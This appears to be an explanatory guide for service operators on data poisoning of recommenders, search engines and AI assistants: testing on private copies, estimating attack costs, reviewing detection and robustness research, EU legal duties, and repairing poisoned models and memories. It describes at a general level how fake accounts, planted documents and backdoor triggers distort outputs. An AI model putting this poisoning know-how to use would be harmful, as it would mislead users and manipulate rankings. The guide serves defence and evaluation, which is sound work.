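An operator can test how its service responds to poisoning by adding increasing amounts of false data to a private copy and measuring what changes. Attack success rates from other systems are only weak evidence of how its own would respond. Once the operator knows how the effect grows with the amount of false data, it can estimate how many accounts, how many days and how much money an attack would take.

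### A test on a copy

1. Copy the data, the models and the software that retrains or reindexes them to a place from which nothing can reach users.
2. Choose the targets, such as 50 products or 50 search queries, and decide in advance how large a change would be unacceptable.
3. Describe the attacker: what they know, how many accounts or pages they control, and how many actions each account takes.
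4. Run the copy several times without false data, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the software's random choices).
5. Add false data at rising rates, for example 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of all profiles.
6. Retrain or reindex after each addition in the same way as the live service.
7. Measure the hit rate or attack success rate for the targets, and check what happened to other items and to overall accuracy.
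8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 with new seeds and new targets.

The runs without false data show how much the results vary on their own. If a product's hit rate ranges from 1.8% to 2.3% across ten such runs, a rise to 2.2% after an attack is not evidence that the attack worked. Results also vary between runs of the same attack. In one test by Mao and colleagues, the hit rate averaged 0.40% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so a single run could have given a misleading figure.

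*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier studies for testing attacks in as few as ten trials. If an attack succeeds in a share p of N trials, the standard error of its success rate is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a success rate of 50%, that is about 16 percentage points with ten trials and 5 points with 100.

The hit rate does not measure movement outside the top of the list. A product that rises from 300th place to 15th still scores zero in a top-ten test, although a slightly larger attack might push it into the top ten. Wang and colleagues describe measures that would detect this rise, including changes in an item's rank and predicted rating. They also name three toolkits for testing recommenders, SDLib, RecAD and ARLib, but say that none covers the full range of systems. Operators of unusual recommenders will probably have to write part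 of the test themselves.

For a search engine or an assistant, the false data consists of documents. The operator of an assistant should measure retrieval and the final answer separately.

### Choosing targets, attackers and filters

The test should include both popular and obscure targets. When Mao and colleagues promoted books from the most popular 5%, the hit rate rose from 0.67% to 0.97%. The hit rate for moderately popular books rose by a similar amount, but from zero. An operator can pick targets at random from each popularity group, then add any items that would do serious harm if promoted, such as an unsafe heater.

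The operator should repeat the test in the black-box, grey-box and white-box settings and compare the results to see how much protection secrecy provides. Mao and colleagues imitated an attacker with outdated data by computing fake profiles from half the users and testing those profiles on a recommender trained on all the users.

An operator should test the service with hand-built patterns and with attacks computed on several surrogate models at once. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested one attack on image classifiers, it succeeded against unfamiliar models 17% of the time if the attacker had used a single surrogate and 69% if the attacker had used several.

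Each test is worth running twice, first with the service's normal filters off and then with them on. The first run measures how much poison the learning method can take, and the second measures how much the whole service can take. The second result is valid only if the false data goes through the same checks as real data. Writing fake profiles straight into the copied database, for example, skips registration limits and device checks. If the copy can't include these checks, the operator can separately estimate what share of fake accounts they would stop.

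### From poison rate to cost

Suppose Larkmarket has 200,000 registered users and plans to offer them personal recommendations. A poison rate of 0.5% means 1,000 fake accounts (strictly 1,005, because the fake accounts also count towards the total). *On Detecting Data Pollution Attacks On Recommender Systems Using Sequential GANs* expresses the limit on an attacker as a budget that the cost of all the fake users can't exceed, and notes that longer sessions use up more of it. In Larkmarket's case, the cost is

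accounts × (price of an account + actions per account × price of an action)

At 20 actions per account, the attacker's 1,000 accounts perform 20,000 actions. At illustrative prices of $0.50 per account and $0.02 per action, the attack costs 1,000 × ($0.50 + $0.40) = $900. If Larkmarket's registration limits allow 50 fake accounts a day and each account spreads its actions over ten days, the attack takes 29 days.

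Larkmarket can compare this with what a seller would gain. Suppose that in the test the attack raises a product's hit rate at 10 from 0.2% to 2.2%, which puts it on 4,000 more users' lists. Suppose also that each of these users sees the list five times a month, that 2% of those views lead to a click and that 5% of clicks lead to a purchase. The seller then gains 20 sales a month, or 60 if the effect lasts three months, as assumed in the table.

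| Larkmarket's protection | Accounts the attacker must create | Cost | Days | Profit per sale needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration limits only | 1,000 | $900 | 29 | $15 |
| Screening also removes 40% of fake accounts | 1,667 | $1,500 | 43 | $25 |
| Each account must first spend $10 | 1,000 | $10,900 | 29 | $182 |

The purchase rule looks by far the best, but the table treats the $10 as lost. A seller whose accounts buy the seller's own goods gets much of the money back.

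A smaller attack may also bring a better return. If 200 accounts raised the hit rate by 0.8 points, the attacker would spend $180, gain 24 sales in three months and break even at a profit of $7.50 per sale. Larkmarket should therefore calculate the return at every rate it tests. If it looked only for the rate that produces a dramatic effect, it could miss the attack a sensible seller would choose.

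Size alone protects a service less than the number of accounts an attacker needs would suggest. On a service with 20 million users, 0.5% is 100,000 accounts, which would cost $90,000. But if the hit rate rose by the same two points, extra sales would also be 100 times as large, so the attack would be just as profitable. The main obstacle would be time, because creating the accounts at 50 a day would take almost five and a half years.

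These calculations assume that the attacker wants sales. Someone who wants to damage a rival or spread a political message may accept a loss.

### How tests mislead

| Shortcut | Likely error | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Using a small or old public dataset | The danger may look larger or smaller than it is | Use current data at full size |
| Leaving out account screening | Overstates the danger | Send fake accounts through a copy of the checks |
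| Retraining only once | Misses poison that fades or spreads | Retrain repeatedly as new data arrives |
| Assuming full knowledge | Overstates what a typical attacker can do | Repeat with public data only |
| Reporting one average | Hides a few badly exposed items | Report the worst results too |
| Comparing a new defence with no defence | Overstates what the new defence adds | Compare it with the filters already in use |

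Wang and colleagues note that most research measures the immediate effect of an attack, although new data may dilute the poison as the recommender keeps learning. Feedback loops can instead strengthen the poison's effect. The operator can't fully determine from old logs which effect is stronger, because they don't show how users would have reacted to lists they never saw. The operator therefore has to assume a click rate, and should test both a low and a high one.

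Averages are misleading when an attack affects some items much more than others. If an attack raises the hit rate by 20 points for five items out of 100 and does nothing for the rest, the average rise is one point. Some users are also harder to reach than others, and *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) describes an attacker who estimates this difficulty for each user and divides the fake accounts accordingly. A test that spreads its fake accounts evenly may therefore understate what a careful attacker could do.

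The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues provides the best evidence on how much the set-up matters. They reproduced four attacks on image classifiers under conditions close to those of the original studies, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Feature collision and convex polytope make the classifier misclassify one chosen image, while the other two attacks plant backdoors. The table shows the success rates of all four attacks.

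| Attack | Original conditions | Common training methods | Model unlike the attacker's | 1% poison in 500 images | 1% poison in 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 46% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 16% | 100% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 86% | 6% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 2% | 26% | 53% |

The common training methods included randomly cropping and flipping the training images, which many developers do anyway to improve accuracy. The study's text gives 19% for convex polytope under these conditions, but its detailed results give 12%. The figure for the clean-label backdoor stayed at 86% on a dissimilar model because its original test had already used one.

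The poison rate was 1% in both of the last two columns, but as the dataset grew, the clean-label backdoor went from almost never working to almost always working, while convex polytope became less successful. An operator therefore can't assume that a test with 1% poison on a tenth of its data shows how the full service would respond.

These percentages don't apply to recommenders or search engines, which learn from different data. They also don't show that poisoning is harmless, because a newer attack, Witches' Brew, succeeded in 26% of trials in the standardised test on classifiers trained from scratch, with rates from 8% to 45% depending on the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the methods aren't a practical threat but that some recent ones are concerning.

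### The dispute over realism

Some researchers argue that published attacks overstate the danger because real attackers have less data and access than the attacks assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders couldn't access their training data, and 6.6% said it was publicly accessible. By contrast, 13 of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more.

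The survey is weaker evidence about recommenders and search engines than about AI in general. Its respondents worked in fields such as healthcare, cybersecurity and car manufacturing, whereas a review site has to accept data from the public. Even so, about 17% of respondents with closed training data took more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker might alter it before collection. The review of poisoning papers focused on images, and many attacks on recommenders assume that far less than 10% of the training data is poisoned.

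Researchers have also questioned how much attackers know about a recommender. *Spattack* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that attackers have every user's complete history. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn by automatically collecting public ratings. The attacker could reconstruct up to 65% of the neighbourhoods of similar users or items on a medium-sized dataset and up to 90% on a small one. Hand-built fake profiles based on this information usually failed, but some attacks worked on the smaller datasets, so small shops may be more vulnerable than large platforms.

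Others argue that crude attacks are already profitable. Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007), in *Attacking Recommender Systems*, compared the costs and benefits of inserting false ratings and concluded that attackers make a profit even after paying for the ratings. Their analysis is old, but the sellers who bought fake Amazon reviews in 2019 and 2020 apparently thought the same, and they didn't need a ratings table or a surrogate model.

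Yang and colleagues argue that an operator who tests a service only with unrealistic attacks may overestimate its safety, because an attack that needs information no outsider has would probably fail against a real service. They say that a practical attack should need little knowledge, work on unfamiliar systems and be hard to detect.

The two sides are partly discussing different attacks. There is good evidence that people manipulate ratings and reviews for money, but only weak evidence that anyone outside a laboratory uses surrogate models to compute fake profiles. Operators hold most of the evidence that could settle the matter, and they seldom publish their losses. *Attacks and detections in recommender systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that existing defences rarely deal with real data in which the fake accounts are unlabelled.

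An operator could partly test how much poisoning its service can withstand by comparing its recommendations with and without the accounts it knows to be fake. A music service could do the same with plays it knows to be false. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of fakes the operator missed.

In a stronger test, independent testers would get public data and a fixed budget, say $5,000, to attack full-size copies of several large services with all filters on. If they repeatedly failed to promote randomly chosen items, that would support the view that published attacks overstate the danger. If they succeeded at a cost below the likely gain, operators would have little reason to dismiss computed attacks as merely theoretical. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study certain risks, and these requests may eventually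 provide some of this evidence.

### Limits on live tests

A copy of a service can't reproduce some things, such as how quickly moderators notice a campaign. But a live test affects real customers and sellers, as the 2017 experiments with false visits did, and its effects can be hard to undo.

If an operator must test its live service, it can use an invented product, show the altered lists only to staff accounts, and record every false action so it can remove them all. It should also exclude those actions from training and sales reports, and set an end date for the test.

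Outside researchers face tighter limits. Creating fake accounts usually breaks a platform's terms of service and may break the law. Researchers should get the operator's written permission or work within a published testing policy, and seek an ethics review that considers sellers as well as users. If they find a weakness, they should report it privately and give the operator time to fix it before publishing the details.

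### Duties under EU law

The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines as very large, generally when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires these services to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to consumer protection, public health and elections. The assessment must examine how intentional manipulation of the service, including inauthentic use or automated exploitation, affects these risks. This would cover campaigns by fake accounts.

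Article 34 doesn't prescribe a poisoning test or set an acceptable poison rate, but Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the possible ways to reduce the risks, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit. A platform that had never measured how fake accounts affect its recommendations could struggle to defend its assessment to an auditor. Larkmarket, with 200,000 users, is far too small for these duties to apply.

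Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly mentions data poisoning, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. Once it applies, these systems will have to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Where appropriate, this will include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data. Developers of systems that keep learning after deployment will also have to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

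Most shop recommenders, review classifiers and web search engines aren't high-risk under the Act. A system that ranks job applicants generally is, even if it uses much the same technology as a product recommender. A company that sells one ranking engine to both shops and recruiters should therefore check the law for each use.

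## Screening inputs, limiting their influence and repairing the damage

An operator can screen out false data when it arrives, limit how much the accepted data can change the service's results, and repair the service after an attack. But screening also rejects some honest users' data, limits make the service slower to reflect real changes in taste, and repairs can discard good data along with the bad.

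### Accounts and purchases

An operator can start with simple account checks that require no rating data, and hold back ratings from accounts that are a few hours old, share a device with many others, or have never bought anything. This makes mass registration less useful, but it also delays ratings from honest new users, who may be most of the customers on a new site. Attackers respond by registering accounts long before they need them or by buying established ones, like those the GEO seller posted from on Toutiao.

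Recruited reviewers can pass a purchase check, as they did on Amazon. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) use public Amazon data to estimate that about one in eight five-star reviews with a verified purchase belongs to a group that shows strong evidence of organised recruiting. Not all of these reviews are proven fakes.

### What one profile shows

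Once an account has rated a few items, the operator can measure how far its ratings are from everyone else's. A common measure, described by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) in *Robust Recommender System*, is

(sum over the user's items of |user's rating − item's average| / number of ratings the item has) / number of items the user rated

Dividing by the number of ratings each item has gives more weight to obscure items, where one false rating does the most harm. Suppose a fake profile rates two famous films at exactly their averages and gives a 5 to an obscure film with ten ratings averaging 2. Using the averages from before the attack, the profile scores (3/10) / 3 = 0.1. A user who gave the obscure film a 2 instead would score 0. But an honest fan who gave it a 5 would also score 0.1, so the measure penalises unusual taste. An attacker can also lower the fake profile's score by adding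 ordinary ratings. Another 27, each equal to its film's average, would bring it down to 0.01.

A large attack can make honest users look more suspicious than the fake profiles. If 50 fake profiles give the obscure film a 5, its average rises to 4.5. With this new average, each fake profile scores only about 0.003, while an honest user who rated the same two famous films and gave the obscure one a 2 scores about 0.014. The operator should therefore use averages from before any sudden surge of ratings.

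Another feature is the average correlation between a profile and its most similar neighbours. Zhang and colleagues report that fake profiles typically score low, which fits profiles with random fillers, because they resemble nobody. Other detectors look for users who are unusually similar to someone else, since one program may have generated many near-copies. Both kinds of fake exist, so an operator should examine both ends of the ranking. But honest people who have only seen the year's biggest films also resemble one another closely, and an attacker can avoid near-copies by varying the profiles.

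### Groups and timing

Coordinated accounts are often easier to recognise as a group than individually. According to *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection*, earlier research found that fake reviewers tend to review the same set of products within a short period. Twenty accounts that review the same five obscure products in one week deserve attention, even if every review looks normal. A book club or a discount campaign can produce the same pattern, so staff should look for an innocent explanation before removing anything.

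He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, looked for products that share reviewers. Most products draw reviewers from millions of customers, but sellers who buy reviews must use the much smaller pool of people who sell them. The researchers compared the roughly 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers they had seen recruiting reviewers with 2,714 competing products. They trained classifiers on 80% of the products and tested them on the rest.

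| Evidence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 0.890 |
| Ratings, timing and other review data | 0.874 |
| Review text | 0.857 |
| Images | 0.592 |
| Everything together | 0.932 |

Shared reviewers were only slightly more informative than ratings and timing. Their main advantage is that they are hard to hide. A seller can easily ask for different wording or spread reviews over several weeks, but has to find people outside the usual recruiting groups to avoid sharing reviewers.

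The classifier that used everything caught 83% of the products with bought reviews and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. More than a third of the products in the study had bought reviews, which is probably far more than in an ordinary shop. If 2% of 100,000 products had bought reviews, the same classifier would flag 1,664 of them, along with about 11,660 products without bought reviews.

The method can also work without known examples. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the researchers flagged about 1,500 of 65,000 home and kitchen products because they were so closely connected. The researchers' own model then indicated that many of these had probably bought reviews, but that isn't independent confirmation. In a better check by Overgoor and colleagues, 87% of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews that their method found belonged to products that had separately turned up in recruiting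 groups.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) report in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* that the detectors they tested were less effective against a coordinated group of fake accounts that adapted its behaviour to feedback.

### Six detectors against six attacks

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, compared six detectors on data about films, news and clothing. They simulated six attacks, from random profiles to computed ones, and set the number of fake profiles at 1% of the number of genuine users. Their detector, SemanticShield, first uses a filter that needs little computation to pick out users who closely resemble another user or who mostly choose unpopular items. A small language model then uses item titles and descriptions to assess whether each of these users' choices fit together, and labels the user real or fake accordingly.

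The table shows the average share of fakes caught, followed by the share of genuine users wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21%, 17% | 34%, 44% | 26%, 32% |
| CBS | 95%, 1.6% | 86%, 1.7% | 77%, 1.8% |
| GAGE | 40%, 25% | 83%, 5.3% | 89%, 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA | 59%, 10% | 81%, 17% | 65%, 7.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, a general language model | 93%, 0.7% | 86%, 1.0% | 92%, 2.3% |
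| SemanticShield | 100%, 0.07% | 99%, 0.2% | 99.7%, 0.5% |

These averages hide some complete failures. On the film data, GAGE caught every fake from the bandwagon attack but none from the random attack, which is the simplest. PCA-VarSelect caught no fakes in four of the six film tests while flagging about 17% of genuine users. Even CBS, the steadiest of the older detectors, caught only 27% of the fakes from one computed attack on the clothing data. An operator who tests a detector against a single attack could easily misjudge how well it works.

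SemanticShield's near-perfect results are partly due to its training on fakes generated by the same six attacks on the same three datasets. It also caught at least 96.7% of fakes from two attacks it hadn't been trained on, which is better evidence that it works. But none of these attacks was designed to fool a detector that reads item descriptions. Li and colleagues didn't test the segment attack, which builds profiles around one group's favourites, so its choices would fit together much better than random ones.

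### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

As with generated reviews, even a good detector's flags are unreliable when fakes are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 are fake. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts will flag

9,500 fake accounts + 99,900 honest accounts = 109,400 accounts

Only 8.7% of the flagged accounts are fake. If the operator banned all of them, it would lose more than ten honest customers for every fake account it removed, and 500 fakes would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the fake share of flagged accounts to 49%. SemanticShield's false-alarm rate on the clothing data, about 0.5%, would raise it to about 16%.

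A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If investigators examine payments and devices, and confirm as fake 90% of the flagged fakes and 2% of the flagged honest accounts, 8,550 fake and 1,998 honest accounts remain. Fakes then make up 81% of the flagged accounts. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two detectors that both treat unusual taste as suspicious would tend to flag the same honest people.

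The operator can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. It could immediately give a flagged account's ratings less weight, ask for verification if a second signal also suggests manipulation, and ban the account only after an investigation. An honest user flagged by mistake would then lose some influence on other people's recommendations, which is much less serious than losing an account.

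### Caps, delays and medians

Since screening always misses some fakes, the operator should also limit what any one account can change. For each pair of items, the operator might count only one joint visit per account. An attacker who needed 36 false joint visits to get the target into the kettle's "also viewed" list would then need 36 accounts instead of one. Caps also reduce the influence of honest enthusiasts, and they are hard to apply to visitors without accounts. A cap on each internet address would treat everyone in an office as one person.

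New accounts can start with a low weight and gain influence over time. If the 50 fake profiles that rated the obscure film each had a weight of 0.1, they would count as only five ratings, and the film's average would rise from 2 to (10 × 2 + 5 × 5) / 15 = 3, not 4.5. The delay also gives investigators time to find the group. But an attacker who can wait will eventually get full weight, and recommendations will be slower to reflect what the newest customers like.

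Medians and trimmed means limit the effect of extreme ratings. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the ratings from each end, highest and lowest, before averaging the rest. Suppose the obscure film's ten honest ratings are two 1s, six 2s and two 3s. The table shows the effect of adding 5s when the trimmed mean drops a fifth of the ratings, rounded down, from each end.

| Fake ratings of 5 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
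|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 11 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5 |

Five fake ratings don't change the median, but it does worst of all once fakes outnumber honest ratings. This can easily happen to new items, which have few honest ratings. The median also hides the opinions of honest minorities. If 70% of buyers give a heater five stars and 30% give it one star because it overheats, the median is five stars, so an operator should also show the spread of ratings.

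Some training methods apply the same idea to whole examples, leaving out those that the model fits worst. This would have failed against the poisoned tweets about AI, because the classifier fitted them unusually well.

### Training a model to resist false data

A recommender can also give suspicious users less weight during training. GraphRfi, one of the methods in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, multiplies each user's contribution to the training loss by the estimated probability that the user is genuine. A user with a probability of 0.2 counts a fifth as much as one with a probability of 1.

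At each step, adversarial training finds a small change to the model's parameters that would do the most harm, then adjusts the model so that it still works after that change. It doesn't try to identify attackers. If a user prefers film A to film B and the model scores A only slightly higher, a small change could reverse the order. Training widens the gap until such a change can't reverse it. Methods usually change the parameters rather than the inputs because an input such as a film's identity can't change by a small amount.

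Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on news data under a bandwagon attack. The table uses NDCG at 20, which is higher when relevant items are closer to the top of a list of 20. A good defence limits the target's rise and keeps accuracy high.

| Recommender | Defence | Rise in the target's score | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | None | 0.055 | 0.69 |
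| Matrix factorisation | GraphRfi | 0.050 | 0.67 |
| Matrix factorisation | Adversarial training (APR) | 0.026 | 0.70 |
| Matrix factorisation | Adversarial training with varied changes (PamaCF) | 0.006 | 0.71 |
| Sequential (SASRec) | None | 0.083 | 6.50 |
| Sequential (SASRec) | GraphRfi | 0.067 | 6.35 |
| Sequential (SASRec) | Detection with a language model (LoRec) | 0.003 | 6.52 |
| Sequential (SASRec) | Adversarial training (APR) | 0.088 | 6.14 |

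Adversarial training worked well on matrix factorisation. On the sequential recommender, which predicts a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones, it slightly helped the attacker and reduced accuracy. A defence that works on one kind of recommender therefore may not work on another. The comparison covers only one dataset and one hand-built attack, so it doesn't show which defence is best in general.

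According to the survey, robustness often reduces accuracy on clean data, although PamaCF improved both in this case. Protection can also be uneven. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) points out that an attack may affect only a minority of users, and that training against changes of the same small size for every user protects that minority too little.

### A vote that false accounts can't easily win

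Attackers can design new profiles to get around any of these defences. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) aims to prevent this with a guarantee that holds whatever the fake profiles contain. The method trains many recommenders on small random samples of users and combines their outputs by vote.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 users are fake. The probability that a random sample of 100 users contains none of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. (It is 60.4% if no user can appear twice in a sample, as in PORE.) If 1,000 recommenders are each trained on such a sample, about 606 will have no fake profiles in their training data, and the attacker can influence at most the other 394.

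In a simplified vote, suppose 900 of the 1,000 recommenders would suggest a kettle without an attack. Even if all 394 affected recommenders dropped it, 506 would still suggest it. A target that no unaffected recommender suggests could get at most 394 votes, so it couldn't overtake the kettle. An item that started with 600 votes could fall to 206 and lose its place.

With 100 fake users, only about 37% of the samples would be clean, and even the popular kettle would no longer be safe. Reducing each sample to 50 users would bring the figure back to about 61%, but recommenders trained on fewer people are usually less accurate.

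PORE calculates a number r for each user and guarantees that at least r of the N items the user would have seen without an attack stay on the list, as long as there are no more than a stated number of fake accounts. Jia and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about the system and can give each fake account any number of ratings, so the guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the system secret.

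The loss of accuracy was small in their tests. On a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users, the share of top-ten recommendations that the user had actually rated fell from 27.0% to 26.3% with an item-based recommender and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% with another method.

PORE requires much more computation because it trains 100,000 recommenders by default. Each one makes suggestions only to the users in its own sample. With samples of 500, each of the 6,040 MovieLens users gets about 8,300 votes. On a service with 10 million users, the same number of recommenders would give each user only about five. Calculating the guarantee also requires clean data, which an operator already under attack may not have.

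PORE's main limitation is that it protects the list as a whole but does not limit how many users will see a promoted item. If it guarantees eight of a user's ten recommendations, a seller who wants only one place may still be able to take one of the other two. Jia and colleagues leave a guarantee against promotion to future work.

### Tracing and removing the poison

Repair depends on data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and what the service made from it. For a review at Larkmarket, the record would include the account, the time, the feed that delivered the review, the training runs that used it, and any summary or stored memory that repeats it. Without this record, staff can delete the review but won't know where else it was used.

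Rollback, which restores an earlier version of a model, index or table, is usually the fastest repair. The operator needs to know when the attack began but not which accounts took part. If false clicks started on 1 March and staff notice them on 20 March, they can restore the 28 February ranking model the same day. The restored model will lack almost three weeks of genuine clicks until staff retrain it. Before retraining, they have to remove the false clicks from the logs, or the model will learn from them again.

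Retraining from scratch without the suspect data is slower but more thorough, because the removed data has no direct influence on the new parameters. Starting from the poisoned parameters and training a little further takes less compute, but it may leave some of the fault in place. The result also depends on how accurate the list of suspects is. In the base-rate example, removing all 109,400 flagged accounts would discard the ratings of 99,900 honest users and leave 500 fakes in the data. Losing 1% of honest users might not hurt overall accuracy much, but it could hurt people with unusual tastes if the detector tends to flag them.

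An operator can reduce the retraining needed to remove an account by dividing users into groups and training a separate model on each. With ten groups, removing one account means retraining only one model. This works better for a single deletion request than for an attack, because 1,000 fake accounts assigned at random would almost certainly affect all ten groups.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing parameters to an estimate of what they would have been without the suspect data. Influence functions, which attackers use to choose fake profiles, can provide this estimate. The earlier toy model divides the sum of an item's ratings by their number plus one, so two genuine ratings of 2 and one fake 5 gave 9/4 = 2.25. The estimated correction is (5 − 2.25)/4, or about 0.69, which lowers the result to 1.56. Retraining without the fake rating would give 1.33, so about a quarter of the false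 increase remains.

With 99 genuine ratings, only about 1% of the false increase would remain. In this model, approximate unlearning is therefore least accurate for items with few ratings, which are often the ones attackers promote. It can still serve as a temporary repair while the operator retrains.

To repair a search index, the operator has to delete the planted document and its embedding, along with cached search results, saved answers and summaries that repeat its claims. Removing only the original is not enough, as Doubao showed when it kept citing articles after they were deleted. In an assistant's memory, the operator should search for entries that came from the same page or link, delete them, and tell users what it deleted and why.

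### Checking that the effect is gone

The best way to check a repair is to compare the repaired service with one that never saw the suspect data. As in a poisoning test, the operator can train several clean copies with different random seeds. If the repair worked, the target's hit rate should fall within the clean copies' range.

Zhang and colleagues point out that hit rates and accuracy can stay the same even when the lists change, so the operator should also compare the lists. A simple measure is the number of items that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on either. Two top-ten lists with eight items in common score 8/12, or 0.67. Clean copies will differ a little from one another, so the operator should check whether the repaired service differs from them by more than they differ from each other.

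This comparison can't reveal fakes that the detector missed, because they are in the clean copies as well. If there are any, the repaired service will match the copies while still promoting the target. Data from before the attack provides a second reference. The operator can also test the whole repair on a private copy by adding its own fake profiles, running the detector and the repair, and measuring how much of the promotion remains.

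Backdoors need a separate test. If investigators know the trigger, they can add it to new examples and see how the model responds. After an attack that used a planted document, they should run the affected searches in several wordings and ask the assistant the same questions in a new conversation, with and without its stored memories. They should repeat the tests after the next few training runs, because genuine clicks that resulted from the attack may lead the system to promote the target again.

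### What carries over between services

Signs of coordination are useful for all three kinds of service, because people who plant ratings, reviews or web pages usually need many accounts. A review site can inspect those accounts directly, but a search engine or an assistant often has only the finished pages and must rely on weaker evidence, such as copied headlines. TrustRank gives unknown websites no trust until other sites link to them, much as delayed weighting limits the influence of new accounts.

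Defenses based on rating deviations or medians need numbers on a shared scale, so they work for star ratings but not for passages of text. Text filters don't work on ratings, and they miss false claims that are fluently written. Voting is easier to apply across different systems. Researchers used it to protect classifiers before Jia and colleagues adapted it to recommenders, and an assistant could use it by giving more weight to claims that several independent sources support.

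Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied input filters for classifiers that update after every example, as a sentiment tool or spam filter might. They proved that limiting only the size of each input is a weak defence. Having someone other than the attacker label the examples helped only under certain conditions, because the attacker still chose the content.

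Filters that compared new examples with typical positive and negative ones could do better, but the researchers assumed that the operator already had clean data. They also reject some honest examples. These filters worked best when the two classes were easy to tell apart, so they would probably protect a tool that separates strongly negative reviews from strongly positive ones better than one that has to judge mixed or sarcastic reviews.

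Systems without fitted parameters, such as a neighbourhood recommender or PageRank, don't need unlearning. The operator can also confirm their repair more easily, by checking the calculation directly.

The next table matches possible measures to Larkmarket's data streams and adds the ratings behind its planned personal recommendations.

| Stream | Screening | Limit on influence | Repair | Cost to honest users |
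|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views behind "also viewed" | Look for bursts of visits to the same two pages | Count each pair of items once per session and set a minimum number of visits | Subtract the false visits, using session records | New items take longer to appear |
| Ratings for personal recommendations | Check deviation, similarity and groups | Cap accounts and give new ones less weight | Delete the ratings and retrain | Newcomers have less influence |
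| Larkmarket's own reviews | Check purchases and shared reviewers | Show the spread of ratings beside the average | Delete the reviews, recount and rewrite summaries | Some real reviews appear late |
| Partner's reviews | Require account names and timestamps | Keep a separate average | Remove the feed and recount | Some products have fewer reviews |
| Search queries and clicks | Look for repeated searches by linked accounts | Count one click per person for each query | Roll back, delete the clicks and retrain | Rankings respond more slowly to real trends |
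| Item descriptions | Compare each edit with the old text | Delay the effect of large edits on ranking | Restore the text and recalculate its embedding | Sellers wait for updates |
| Web pages retrieved | Check pages that the public can edit, especially on health and safety | Count matching pages from one group as one source | Block the page and purge copies | Answers lose some first-hand advice |
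| Assistant memory | Ask before storing a preference | Use a preference only for the subject it concerns | Delete the entry and any copies | Users answer more questions |
| Downloaded embedding model | Verify the publisher and checksum, then run test searches | Combine its results with word matching | Replace the model and recalculate every embedding | Search quality may change during the switch |
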